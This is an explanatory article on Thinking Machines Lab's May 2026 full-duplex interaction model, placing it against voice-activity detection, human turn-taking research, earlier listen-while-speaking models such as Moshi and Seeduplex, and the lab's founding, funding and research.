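# Thinking Machines Lab's full-duplex interaction models of May 2026

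## How voice assistants took turns

TML-Interaction-Small is an AI model that takes in sound, video and text while it speaks. Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, announced it as a research preview on 11 May 2026. The announcement post, *Interaction Models*, uses the term "interaction model" for a model that learns in training to manage a live exchange itself, with no outside component to tell it when to talk. Engineers call a system that can listen and speak at once full-duplex, after telephone lines that carry both voices together. In a half-duplex system, such as a walkie-talkie, one party has to finish before the other can begin.

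Most commercial voice assistants of the time were half-duplex, and the lab designed its model against their particular faults.

### Three designs

ChatGPT's voice feature has gone through three designs, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes. The original version chained three models. A speech-to-text model transcribed the user's speech, a large language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. Each model had to wait for the one before it, so the delays added up. The chain also ignored tone and pacing, as OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) point out in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. The language model received the same text whether a user said "fine" cheerfully or resentfully.

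Advanced Voice Mode, the second design, replaced the chain with a single speech-to-speech model. Replies came sooner and kept more of the information lost in a transcript. The conversation still ran in turns. The large model could start work only after a separate, much smaller program determined that the user had finished. Once the model began talking, it took in nothing new until it finished or was interrupted. Thinking Machines describes this as perception that "freezes".

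A full-duplex model, the third design, processes incoming audio while it speaks. Many times a second, the model itself determines whether to speak, stay silent, interrupt or stop, without a separate program to manage turns. Moshi, an earlier and smaller research model, worked this way, and so does GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026. TML-Interaction-Small works in steps of 200 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second), which the lab calls micro-turns.

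### Guessing the end of a turn from silence

The small program that detects the end of a turn usually relies on voice-activity detection, or VAD. Together AI's *Voice activity detection* describes a version in which a dedicated model estimates the probability that each short frame of incoming sound contains speech, then compares that probability with a threshold. The detector closes the segment after enough silence.

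Developers choose the detector's settings. The example settings in OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* use an activation threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and end a turn after 500 ms of silence. They also keep the 300 ms of sound from before speech was detected, so the first syllable isn't cut off. Together AI suggests waiting 1,000 ms for telephone recordings, because callers often pause mid-sentence.

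Neither wait is right. Suppose a user says "Remind me to call the dentist on", pauses for 700 ms to think of the day, and then says "Thursday morning". Suppose also that the model takes 300 ms to produce its first sound after the detector marks the turn as finished.

With a threshold of 500 ms, the detector ends the turn during the pause and sends the model a request that doesn't include the day. The user starts speaking again at 700 ms. At 800 ms the assistant begins to ask which day, while the user is saying "Thursday". If the developer has set new speech to interrupt a reply, as OpenAI's example does, the assistant may then stop too, and the user and the assistant have to work out who was talking.

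With a threshold of 1,000 ms, the pause does not end the turn, and the model receives the whole sentence. After "morning", however, the detector waits for a full second of silence before it closes the turn, so the reply starts 1.3 seconds after the user has finished. The same one-second wait precedes every reply, even the reply to a plain "yes". Any threshold above 700 ms would have kept this sentence whole, but it would also delay every reply by more than 700 ms.

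Pauses of this length are ordinary. Heldner and Edlund (2010), in *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, measured silences in Swedish and English recordings of pairs of people working on a map task. The median pause within one person's speech lasted 640 ms in Swedish and 580 ms in English. The median silence between speakers was shorter, at 520 and 470 ms. This is a problem for a detector that treats a long silence as the end of a turn. Their counts imply that roughly six in ten silences longer than 500 ms were pauses after which the same person carried on, and the proportion is almost the same for silences longer than 1,000 ms.

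A longer wait still makes a machine less likely to mistake a pause for the end of a turn, because many pauses end before the wait does, while a user who has finished will normally stay quiet until the machine answers. In the English recordings, 56% of pauses lasted more than 500 ms and 28% lasted more than 1,000 ms. Doubling the wait from 500 ms to 1,000 ms would halve the false endings, but the machine would still interrupt 28% of pauses. The recordings were of people talking to people, and users may pause differently with a machine, but a longer wait would still mean fewer interruptions and slower replies.

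OpenAI also offers a more advanced detector, semantic VAD, which uses the user's words to estimate how likely they are to have finished. It waits longer after a sentence that trails off in "ummm" than after a firm statement. This would probably help in the dentist example, because a sentence that stops at "on" is plainly unfinished. It would help less when someone says "Book a table for Friday", pauses, and adds "or maybe Saturday", because the first part is a complete request. *Server events*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, also warns that the semantic method may be slower. Thinking Machines complains that all such components are much less intelligent than the model they control. That seems fair, at least in that the component that controls when the assistant speaks is the least able to interpret what the user is saying.

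### How people do it

People take turns faster than either threshold would allow. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured the time between the end of a yes-no question and the start of the response in ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. Speakers of every language tended to avoid both overlap and long silence, and the average for each language fell within 250 ms of the average across all ten. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a later review, reports that overall mean as 208 ms, with Japanese speakers fastest at 7 ms and Danish speakers slowest at 469 ms. Some slow answers pull the mean up, so the typical response was quicker. *Speaker-change offsets*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives the study's overall median as 100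 ms and its most common value as zero.

A larger study has since found a lower average of 59 ms. In *From text to talk*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022) measured every change of speaker in two-person stretches of recorded talk in 24 languages, whether or not a question came first. They found that 46% of turns began slightly before the previous one ended. They present the study as a replication of the 2009 result with more data. The timing was not radically different when they looked separately at likely question-and-answer pairs in ten languages, so including other kinds of turns does not obviously explain the lower average.

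*Overrated gaps* (Corps, Knudsen and Meyer, 2022) raises a more basic doubt about all these averages. It examined Dutch, German and English conversations and found that a large share of the stretches of speech researchers had treated as turns were only one or two words long. Speakers often continued something they had been saying earlier instead of responding to the stretch just before their own. A gap of 200 ms is therefore only a rough standard for a voice assistant, because it describes the rhythm of talk in general better than the time a person takes to answer a question.

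In *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, Levinson and Torreira (2015) compare the typical gap between speakers, about 200 ms, with laboratory evidence that a speaker needs 600 ms or more to prepare a single word. They conclude that listeners predict how a turn will end and start preparing an answer while the other person is still talking. Heldner and Edlund are less sure that prediction explains so much. In their recordings, 41–45% of speaker changes came after a gap of more than 200 ms, which they take to be long enough for a listener to react to the other person stopping, or to the intonation just before. Levinson and Torreira reply that a listener needs about 200 ms just to recognise silence, and that a response chosen after that would start some 550 ms after the speaker stopped. By their estimate, reaction to silence explains only a minority of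 changes. Both sides accept that people start many turns too early to be reacting to silence, which is the only cue a silence detector uses.

People also read meaning into a late reply. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 ms or more in conversation tend to come before unwelcome responses such as refusals, and that listeners in experiments infer such a response from gaps of 600 ms. An assistant that waits a full second before saying "yes, of course" is pausing as long as people often do before saying no. Those studies did not test whether users interpret a machine's pauses the same way.

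Much of the overlap in conversation consists of backchannels, short sounds such as "mhm" or "yeah" that show the listener's attention and invite the speaker to go on, without claiming the turn. Levinson and Torreira checked 200 overlaps from English telephone calls and found a backchannel or a brief word of agreement in 73% of them. Habits differ between languages. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld found that such signals made up 21% of turns in Korean, compared with 8 or 9% in English, and that 73% of the Korean ones overlapped with the other person's speech, compared with 39% of the English ones.

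A half-duplex assistant handles these sounds badly. It cannot say "mhm" while the user is talking, because it produces no output until the user's turn ends. When the user says "mhm" during a long answer, an assistant that detects only whether someone is speaking may treat the encouragement as an interruption and stop answering.

### What happens inside the model

Machine learning models process data in units called tokens. A token can be a word or part of a word in text, or a small slice of sound or image in numerical form. Nearly all current language models use a type of neural network called a transformer, which produces each new token by weighing the earlier ones through an operation called attention.

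A transformer works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the input tokens, many at a time. In decode, it produces output tokens one at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. To avoid repeating work, the system stores intermediate results for every processed token, called keys and values, in a key-value cache. If someone changes an earlier part of the conversation, for instance by shortening it to save space, the stored results no longer match the conversation and the model has to run prefill again. Uberti and Malkani note that this adds delay.

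The simplest turn-based voice system prefills once, when the detector marks the end of the user's turn, and then decodes without interruption until the reply is complete. It cannot process sound that arrives while it is decoding. A full-duplex model has to keep taking in small amounts of input between small amounts of output throughout the conversation.

The most important delay in a voice assistant is turn-taking latency, the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the reply. In a turn-based system, this is the sum of the silence threshold, the time for prefill, the time to decode the first sound, and the network delay. Faster computers shorten prefill and decoding but don't change the silence threshold.

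A mixture-of-experts model is a network with many parts, only a few of which process any one token. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and uses 12 billion of them, or about 4%, for each token. The computer still has to hold the whole model in memory, but the amount of calculation per token is closer to that of a much smaller model, which matters when a reply is due in a fraction of a second.

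### GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini Live

The lab compared its model mainly with voice products from OpenAI and Google. On 7 May 2026, four days before the lab's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, a speech model for developers building their own voice applications. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes it as the company's first voice model with GPT-5-level reasoning. Developers can choose among five levels of reasoning, from "minimal" to "xhigh", and higher levels take longer. The model can process up to 128,000 tokens of a conversation at once, four times the previous limit. According to OpenAI's documentation, speech-to-speech sessions use silence-based voice activity detection (VAD) by default.

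Gemini Live, Google's voice mode for the general public, has run on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live since 26 March 2026. Wu and Ding (2026) report in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that the model answers faster than its predecessor and can follow a conversation for twice as long. Developers got a preview of the model the same day, and Thinking Machines tested that preview. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), lists audio, images, video and text as inputs and audio and text as outputs. Google DeepMind describes the model as processing continuous streams, but a system can receive a continuous stream and still divide it into turns before it answers. Thinking Machines states that all commercial real-time services of the time did this, and that they detected turns by sound alone, even when a camera was running.

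## Full-duplex speech models before May 2026

By the time Thinking Machines announced its model, researchers had spent about four years building models that listen while they speak. These models learned conversational timing long before they could say much of substance. By April 2026 ByteDance had put one into a mass-market app, but knowledge and reasoning were still weak points.

### dGSLM and the two-channel phone call

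Most recordings mix all the speakers into one track, which makes it hard to learn who says what when two people talk at once. *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using 2,000 hours of English telephone calls with each speaker on a separate channel. Its model, dGSLM, used no text. An encoder turned each channel into a string of sound units, with one of 500 possible units for every 20 ms of audio. Two copies of the same transformer, one per speaker, then predicted the next unit on their own channel while also attending to the other channel.

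Without the link between the copies, the generated conversations had huge gaps and overlaps. The linked model's pauses were longer on average than its gaps between speakers, as they are in human conversation.

Human raters scored the generated conversations from 1 to 5. The best version of dGSLM scored 3.70 for natural turn-taking but only 2.48 for meaning, while real recordings scored 4.23 and 4.21. A conventional chain of speech recognition, text model and speech synthesis did worse on turn-taking (2.38) and perhaps slightly better on meaning (2.70). Nguyen and colleagues blamed dGSLM's lack of meaning on the small amount of training data and the very short sound units.

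Nobody could actually talk to dGSLM. It invented both halves of a conversation, and it did not run live.

### How Moshi works

Moshi, from the research lab Kyutai, was the first full-duplex language model to hold a spoken conversation in real time. It was built on Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters that Kyutai also trained (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, *Moshi*, 2024). The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) calls Moshi the first open-source, real-time speech-to-speech dialogue system of its type.

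The process starts with an audio codec, a program that compresses sound and reconstructs it. Kyutai's codec, Mimi, divides sound into 80 ms frames, or 12.5 a second. It represents each frame with eight tokens, each with 2,048 possible values. The first token mainly captures what the speaker is saying, and the other seven capture the voice and other acoustic detail. Mimi uses only sound that has already arrived, so it can work during a live conversation.

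Moshi keeps two of these audio streams side by side, one for the user and one for itself. *NTPP* (2025), a later paper on two-channel speech models, describes how this differs from a turn-based model in terms of probabilities. If *a* is the user's audio and *b* is the model's, a turn-based model predicts each new piece of its reply, bₜ, from its own earlier output and the whole of *a*. Moshi predicts bₜ from what both sides have said so far, b₁…bₜ₋₁ and a₁…aₜ₋₁, so it doesn't have to wait for the user to finish.

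Moshi has no end-of-turn marker. It generates audio in every frame, producing near-silence when it is not talking. During training it also learns to predict the user's audio, but in a live conversation the system discards those predictions and uses the user's actual audio instead.

One speaker's audio has 12.5 frames a second and eight tokens per frame. The resulting 100 tokens a second are too many for a large model to generate one at a time in real time. Kyutai split the work between two transformers. The large one runs once per frame and summarises the conversation so far, and a much smaller one uses that summary to generate the frame's tokens.

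Moshi also generates the text of its own speech as it speaks, a method Kyutai calls Inner Monologue. Each frame begins with a text token, followed by the audio tokens. Text needs fewer tokens than audio, so in English about 65% of the text positions hold only padding. Inner Monologue adds one token per frame to the 16 that the two audio streams already need, and roughly triples the model's accuracy on spoken questions. On the Llama Questions set, accuracy rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. Moshi does not transcribe the user, because live transcription would have required a separate speech recogniser.

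Moshi's theoretical minimum delay is 160 ms. It needs one 80 ms frame to collect audio, and it adds a second by producing the seven acoustic tokens one frame after the first token, which makes the speech clearer. In practice the delay is about 200 ms on a single L4 graphics processor, according to slides from Kyutai's *Moshi* presentation. Moshi adds no further delay by waiting for a set length of silence before it replies.

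Training data was a harder problem, because nearly all of Kyutai's 7 million hours of audio were on a single track. Kyutai used software to separate the speakers, but this produced artificial pairs of streams with no overlapping speech. To teach Moshi real overlap, it used the same collection of telephone calls as dGSLM. Finally, it used more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation to train Moshi to behave like an assistant.

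### What Moshi got wrong

Moshi answered questions less accurately in speech than Helium did in text. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Moshi answered 22.8% of the spoken questions correctly, while Helium answered 56.4% of the written ones. The gaps were smaller on two easier sets, where Moshi scored 26.6% to Helium's 32.3% on one and 62.3% to Helium's 75.0% on the other.

Moshi probably kept most of Helium's knowledge after training on audio. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test given to both models as text, Moshi scored 49.7% and Helium 54.3%. Défossez and colleagues found that Moshi did poorly on questions that were several sentences long or had unusual grammar, which its conversational training had not covered.

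Kyutai reported in its slides that Moshi still "replies too quickly", stays silent or misses the point. NVIDIA later tested Moshi on Full-Duplex-Bench, which measures conversational timing, and found that it started talking during 98% of the pauses in which the user had not yet finished. Removing the silence detector had eliminated the delay it caused, but Moshi still had to learn to distinguish a pause from the end of the user's turn.

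### PersonaPlex and Nemotron VoiceChat

NVIDIA's *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, early 2026) starts from Moshi's weights and adds control over voice and role. Before the conversation begins, the model receives a short voice sample in its own audio stream and a written description of the role in its text stream. It then continues in that voice and role. A developer can, for example, have it play a named insurance agent who has a customer's details and a list of plans.

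The additional training used only about 2,250 hours of synthetic conversation and took six hours on eight processors. In Full-Duplex-Bench, the language model GPT-4o graded answers to users who had interrupted. Moshi scored 0.77 out of 5 and PersonaPlex scored 4.21. A quarter of the training data was enough to reach 4.44, so much of Moshi's weakness as an assistant seems to have come from its last stages of training rather than its two-stream design.

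NVIDIA also trained the released version of PersonaPlex on 1,217 hours of real telephone calls. It spoke during 36% of artificial pauses and 43% of pauses from real conversations, far fewer than Moshi. Google's Gemini Live did better, at 26% and 31%, but it responded to only 66% of finished turns and took 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 91% and 0.17 seconds for PersonaPlex. Gemini's lower rates of speaking during pauses may partly reflect a tendency not to reply. NVIDIA ran all these tests, using an older Gemini Live than the one available in May 2026.

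Roy and colleagues also report that listeners found PersonaPlex more natural than Gemini, but the released version was roughly level with Gemini, scoring 2.95 against 2.80 with margins of error of about ±0.25.

NVIDIA followed with Nemotron 3 VoiceChat in March 2026. Its model card, *Nemotron 3 Voicechat* (2026), describes a 12-billion-parameter network that combines a speech encoder, a 9-billion-parameter text model and a speech decoder. The text model produces only text, which the decoder turns into sound, whereas Moshi's large transformer also has to track all the audio tokens.

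Nemotron averaged 58.1 on VoiceBench, a test of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following for voice assistants. NVIDIA says this was the highest score of any open full-duplex model. Nemotron handled pauses worse than the released PersonaPlex, speaking during 55% of artificial pauses and 69% of real ones. NVIDIA offered the open weights only to developers who qualified for an early-access programme, and the model card limits their use to evaluation.

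### Covo-Audio and Seeduplex

Tencent's *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (February 2026) describes a way to interleave both sides of a conversation in a single sequence. Each 160 ms step contains one unit of the user's audio followed by four audio tokens from the model. When the model is speaking, a text token comes before the four audio tokens to guide the content.

Special tokens control the turns. While the user talks, the model repeatedly outputs a token that means "keep listening". It outputs a second token to start speaking when the user finishes, and a third to stop if the user interrupts. The same network that processes the user's words produces these tokens, which replace an outside detector.

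Tencent's Covo-Audio has 7 billion parameters. Tencent included full-duplex conversation in the model's main training on speech and text, rather than only at the end. It also converted ordinary turn-based dialogues to two channels by inserting interruptions and backchannels at suitable points. Tencent describes the full-duplex version as competitive with the turn-based version, Covo-Audio-Chat, but included only Covo-Audio-Chat in the open-source release.

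ByteDance brought full duplex to a much larger audience. On 9 April 2026, it announced that its full-duplex speech model, Seeduplex, was available throughout its Doubao app, as Yicai Global (2026) also reported. ByteDance's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026) puts the potential audience at hundreds of millions of users. If ByteDance's description of the model is accurate, Seeduplex was already an exception to Thinking Machines' statement that all commercial real-time services divided conversation into turns before answering.

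Seeduplex mainly improved timing and noise handling. It interrupted users 40% less often in complex situations than Doubao's previous half-duplex model, yet started its replies about 250 ms sooner. ByteDance attributes this to the model's use of the meaning of the words as well as the sound. Background noise and other people's voices also triggered or cut off replies half as often. In a comparison on the live app, satisfaction with calls rose by 8.34 percentage points.

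These are ByteDance's own figures, and most are relative to a product that only ByteDance could test this way. The company did not publish the model's size. It acknowledged that Seeduplex was still considerably less fluent overall than human conversation. ByteDance had not yet added backchannels, unprompted speech or visual input, but planned to.

### MiniCPM-o 4.5 and live video

MiniCPM-o 4.5 had combined live video with full-duplex speech by April 2026. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2026) present it in *MiniCPM-o 4.5* as the first full-duplex model to handle sight, sound and text together. It has 9 billion parameters and can run on a personal device with less than 12 GB of memory. It can describe a scene as it changes or give a reminder when something happens, without a new request from the user.

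The model works in one-second steps. In each step it processes the latest images and sound, then produces either text to be spoken or a token that means it is still listening. A small separate decoder produces the audio, so the language model has to generate only three or four text tokens a second.

A model can write text much faster than it can say it. If it writes ten seconds of commentary in one second, the user will hear remarks about a scene that has already changed. MiniCPM-o 4.5 therefore writes only about as much as it can say by the end of each step, and writes less if its speech has fallen behind. This makes its speech somewhat less clear. In a speech test, the English word error rate was 3.93%, compared with 2.38% when the model wrote a fixed amount of text per step.

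One-second steps also make the model slow to react. If a user says "stop" just after a step begins, the model does not process the word until the step ends. *Omni-DuplexEval* (2026), an outside benchmark that ran the model on synchronised sound and video, reports that each step then takes about 150–200 ms to compute.

When Cui and colleagues tried shorter steps, the model's answers became much worse. With steps of 0.2 seconds, the length that Thinking Machines chose, its score fell from 0.65 to 0.45 on MMLU and from 0.36 to 0.09 on spoken questions. The researchers concluded that very short steps gave the model too little information to make stable decisions. The decline was uneven, and steps of 0.1 seconds did better than 0.2 on two of the five tests. The result also comes from one 9-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence about what a much larger one can do.

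Early evidence for the combined ability was limited. The only full-duplex benchmark in the MiniCPM-o 4.5 paper, a test of live sports commentary, had no sound. The model won 54.4% of its comparisons on it, ahead of two other video models at 45.6% and 41.5%. The team used demonstrations to show the model handling sight and sound together. They said the remaining limitations included occasional mispronunciation, unintended switches between English and Chinese, and "relatively simple" proactive behaviour.

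### Sizes and results

The models took different tests, so the results below do not form a ranking.

| Model | Parameters | Step | Selected result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dGSLM (2022) | Not stated | 20 ms | Turn-taking 3.70 out of 5, meaning 2.48 | Its developers |
| Moshi (2024) | 7 billion | 80 ms | 22.8% on spoken TriviaQA | Its developers |
| PersonaPlex, released version (2026) | 7 billion | 80 ms | Spoke during 36–43% of pauses; replied in 0.17 s | Its developers |
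| Covo-Audio (February 2026) | 7 billion | 160 ms | 85.7 on spoken school mathematics, turn-based version | Its developers |
| Nemotron 3 VoiceChat (March 2026) | 12 billion | Not stated | 58.1 on VoiceBench; replied in 0.26 s | Its developers |
| Seeduplex (April 2026) | Not published | Not published | 40% fewer interruptions of users than its predecessor | Its developers |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 (April 2026) | 9 billion | 1 s | Mathematics score of 0.35 live, 0.68 offline | *OmniInteract* |

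### Knowledge and reasoning

All the models with published sizes had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so they would have answered fewer factual questions correctly than the largest commercial models even in text. Comparing the same model's performance with and without live conversation gives a better idea of how much live conversation reduces it.

*OmniInteract* (2026) made such a comparison with MiniCPM-o 4.5. The model scored 0.6833 when it received a complete video of a mathematics question before answering, and 0.3475 when it had to watch, listen and answer live. The score measured only answer quality and did not penalize lateness. The test does not separate the effect of listening while speaking from the effect of seeing the question piece by piece.

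In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a wider pattern, in which full-duplex models reason and follow instructions substantially worse than half-duplex ones. They suggest two causes. One is that hard problems need long chains of reasoning, while live conversation forces a model to make constant small decisions about whether to speak. The other is that the human recordings used to teach timing are mostly casual chat, which is poor training for an assistant.

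They do not think the conflict is unavoidable. In work published in July 2026, they first trained a model as an assistant and then adjusted only its timing, in short stretches around interruptions, backchannels and changes of speaker. They report that timing improved with little change in reasoning. The MiniCPM-o experiments also suggest that the conflict can be avoided. The model scored 0.65 on MMLU when it first decided whether to speak and then chose its words, and 0.56 when it made both decisions at once.

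Another approach is to let a separate component do some of the thinking, as the research systems KAME and MoshiRAG and Alibaba's Qwen omni models do in different ways. Open full-duplex models also had trouble accessing external information. NVIDIA's *Real-time Speech to Speech full duplex model for conversational AI* describes a later version of the company's VoiceChat model as the first open full-duplex model able to call tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, while keeping up a conversation.

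These models also had short memories. Moshi could process only about four minutes of conversation at a time, and NVIDIA trained PersonaPlex on segments shorter than three minutes.

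## Thinking Machines Lab up to the announcement

Thinking Machines Lab was about 15 months old when it announced TML-Interaction-Small. By then it had raised $2 billion, launched a service for customising other developers' models, and published research on training and running models, but little of this suggested that it was building a model for live conversation.

### Founding and funding

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and began raising money within a month. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, reports that people close to her saw no clear product plan then, only a drive to recruit researchers. In February 2025 she announced the company with five co-founders, all formerly of OpenAI. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Murati after a brief stint at its rival Anthropic (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*).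 Barret Zoph had been a vice-president working on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Lilian Weng had been a vice-president in safety research, and Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz had worked on training and evaluation systems. About 20 of the lab's first 30 researchers also came from OpenAI.

In the founding statement on its website, Thinking Machines Lab promises AI that people can understand and customise more easily, and regular publication of research and code. It also proposes building "multimodal systems that work with people collaboratively" instead of focusing solely on autonomous AI. Multimodal systems handle speech and images as well as text. The proposal was an early hint of interaction models, but collaboration was one of several aims. When Murati announced the company, her three priorities were adapting AI to people's needs, building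 foundations for more capable models, and open science.

Investors committed long before the lab had a product. Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives the company's value before the investment, and the $2 billion raised brought it to the $12 billion that the lab confirmed in July 2025. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, joined by investors including NVIDIA, AMD, Accel, Cisco, ServiceNow and Jane Street. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati's record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, described it as the largest seed round, or first major funding of a start-up, in history. Hinchliffe could find out little about what the lab was building, though one source spoke of powerful systems for problems such as climate change and disease.

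Three of the six co-founders had left for Meta or OpenAI by the end of January 2026, though the company still had about 130 employees that April, according to VentureBeat.

### Tinker

The lab launched its first product, Tinker, on 1 October 2025. Tinker is a cloud service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025) reports that Tinker supported more than half a dozen open models at launch. A developer writes the training procedure in Python, which can be done on a laptop. The lab's system then runs it across many processors and recovers from hardware failures.

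Tinker uses LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. This is cheaper than retraining the whole model and lets several customers share the same hardware. One early user, a Stanford group, raised a Llama model's accuracy on chemistry problems from 15% to 50%, according to Contrary Research. The lab opened Tinker to everyone in December 2025.

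### Making a model repeat itself

The lab found in one research post that LoRA could match the results of full fine-tuning. In another, from September 2025, it explained why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and it later used the solution from that post for TML-Interaction-Small.

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, but developers can make it always choose the most likely one. Identical prompts should then produce identical answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, whose lead author was Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab reported asking an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 started to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight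 as "New York City".

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A language model's answer to one user can change with the number of other people using the server, because the server processes several users' requests together in a batch and divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Engineers often attributed this variation to the parallel parts of a graphics processor finishing in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this was not the cause in ordinary use.

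The lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stayed the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, even after some optimisation. Within two weeks, the SGLang project had built on the lab's work in its own software for running models, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

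Exact repetition also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and a training program adjusts the model to favour those that score well. Developers usually generate the answers with separate software, and small numerical differences cause the two programs to compute different probabilities for each token. In the lab's experiment, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this mismatch, but ran smoothly when the numbers matched exactly. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

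### The NVIDIA agreement

On 10 March 2026 the lab agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, NVIDIA's next generation of AI hardware. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) compares this with the power needed for 750,000 homes. The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes ‘significant investment’ in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts the computing commitment alone at tens of billions of dollars, many times what the lab had raised in its seed round. NVIDIA also invested an undisclosed amount in the lab.

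NVIDIA said the purpose was to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, and to provide AI that customers could adapt. The companies planned to start deploying the hardware in early 2027, so it played no part in the model that the lab announced two months later.

### What the lab announced

Thinking Machines announced the model on 11 May 2026 in a technical post with demonstration videos. Nobody outside the lab could use it yet. The company promised a limited preview in the coming months and a wider release later in the year.

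Nine videos accompany the lab's list of capabilities:

| Capability | Videos, by file name | What the lab presents them as showing |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the dialogue | "Animal story" | The model tracks whether a speaker is thinking, self-correcting, yielding the turn or inviting a response |
| Interjecting | "Slouching", "Danger" | The model speaks because of what it hears or sees, even if the user has not finished |
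| Speaking simultaneously | "Anger" | The user and the model talk at the same time, as live translation requires |
| Awareness of time | "QA" | The model keeps track of how much time has passed |
| Using tools while talking | "Uber", "Search" | The model searches, browses or creates a visual display without leaving the conversation |
| Longer sessions | "Diet", "In ear" | The model combines these abilities in a continuous exchange |

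In one demonstration, which VentureBeat describes, the model gives typical human reaction times while it generates a bar chart.

The lab selected these videos, so they show that the model can do these things, but not how reliably. In *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke noted that even in them the model sometimes paused for an uncomfortable half-second. He also thought it "a little shady" to emphasize simultaneous translation so heavily, since any full-duplex audio model could in principle do it.

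The model's size was more clearly new. It has 276 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 40 times as many as Moshi. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it the largest model of known size trained specifically for live interaction. Goedecke thinks reaching this scale with video as well as sound is probably the lab's biggest technical accomplishment.

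The total parameter count somewhat exaggerates the difference, because MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Moshi use all their parameters for every token. TML-Interaction-Small uses 12 billion per token, 1.3 times as many as MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 1.7 times as many as Moshi. Its larger total still gives it room to store more knowledge. The lab had also pretrained larger models, but they were too slow for live conversation. It planned to release larger models later in 2026.

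### What the lab left undisclosed

According to DeepLearning.AI, the lab did not disclose the model's training data and methods, knowledge cutoff, context length, or price, or the architecture of the background model. The lab did explain some of its methods, such as training the interaction model from scratch instead of adding speech to an existing text model.

The lab did not explain where it found suitable training examples or how many were synthetic, which may be the most important omission for other researchers. Kyutai had struggled to find recordings that keep each speaker separate, and TML-Interaction-Small also had to learn when to react to video.

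A model's context length, the amount of a conversation it can process at once, limits how long a session can last before the model loses the beginning of it. Moshi's limit was about four minutes. A model that also processes continuous video must store more for each minute, so outsiders could not tell from the short demonstrations whether it would work for an hour-long session.

The lab did not identify the background model, the slower model that reasons and uses tools while the interaction model keeps talking. This makes some of the test results harder to interpret. Goedecke points out that the score on one test of spoken reasoning rose from 76% to 96% with the background model's help. Goedecke thinks any ordinary language model could fill the role. If the lab used another developer's model, that developer would deserve part of the credit for the improvement.

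VentureBeat also questioned how the models would be licensed. The lab had earlier promised "significant open source components" in its releases, but did not make clear whether these would include interaction models.

### A frontier lab or a specialist

Observers disagreed about the lab's ambitions. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* treats the model as the first in-house evidence for Murati's claim that she can build a real competitor to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Goedecke notes that it was not a frontier model, and doubts that the lab was "willing or able" to compete with those companies on general ability. Goedecke means this partly as praise, and is glad to see a well-funded lab work on something other than a smarter frontier model.

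The evidence is against Goedecke on willingness. The lab's founding statement commits it to models "at the frontier of capabilities" in areas such as science and programming. In the May announcement, the lab also wrote of pushing to the frontier of "agentic intelligence", the ability to carry out long tasks with tools. The AI newsletter Latent Space (2026) saw the planned combination of background agents and interaction models as an intriguing hint of the lab's next steps.

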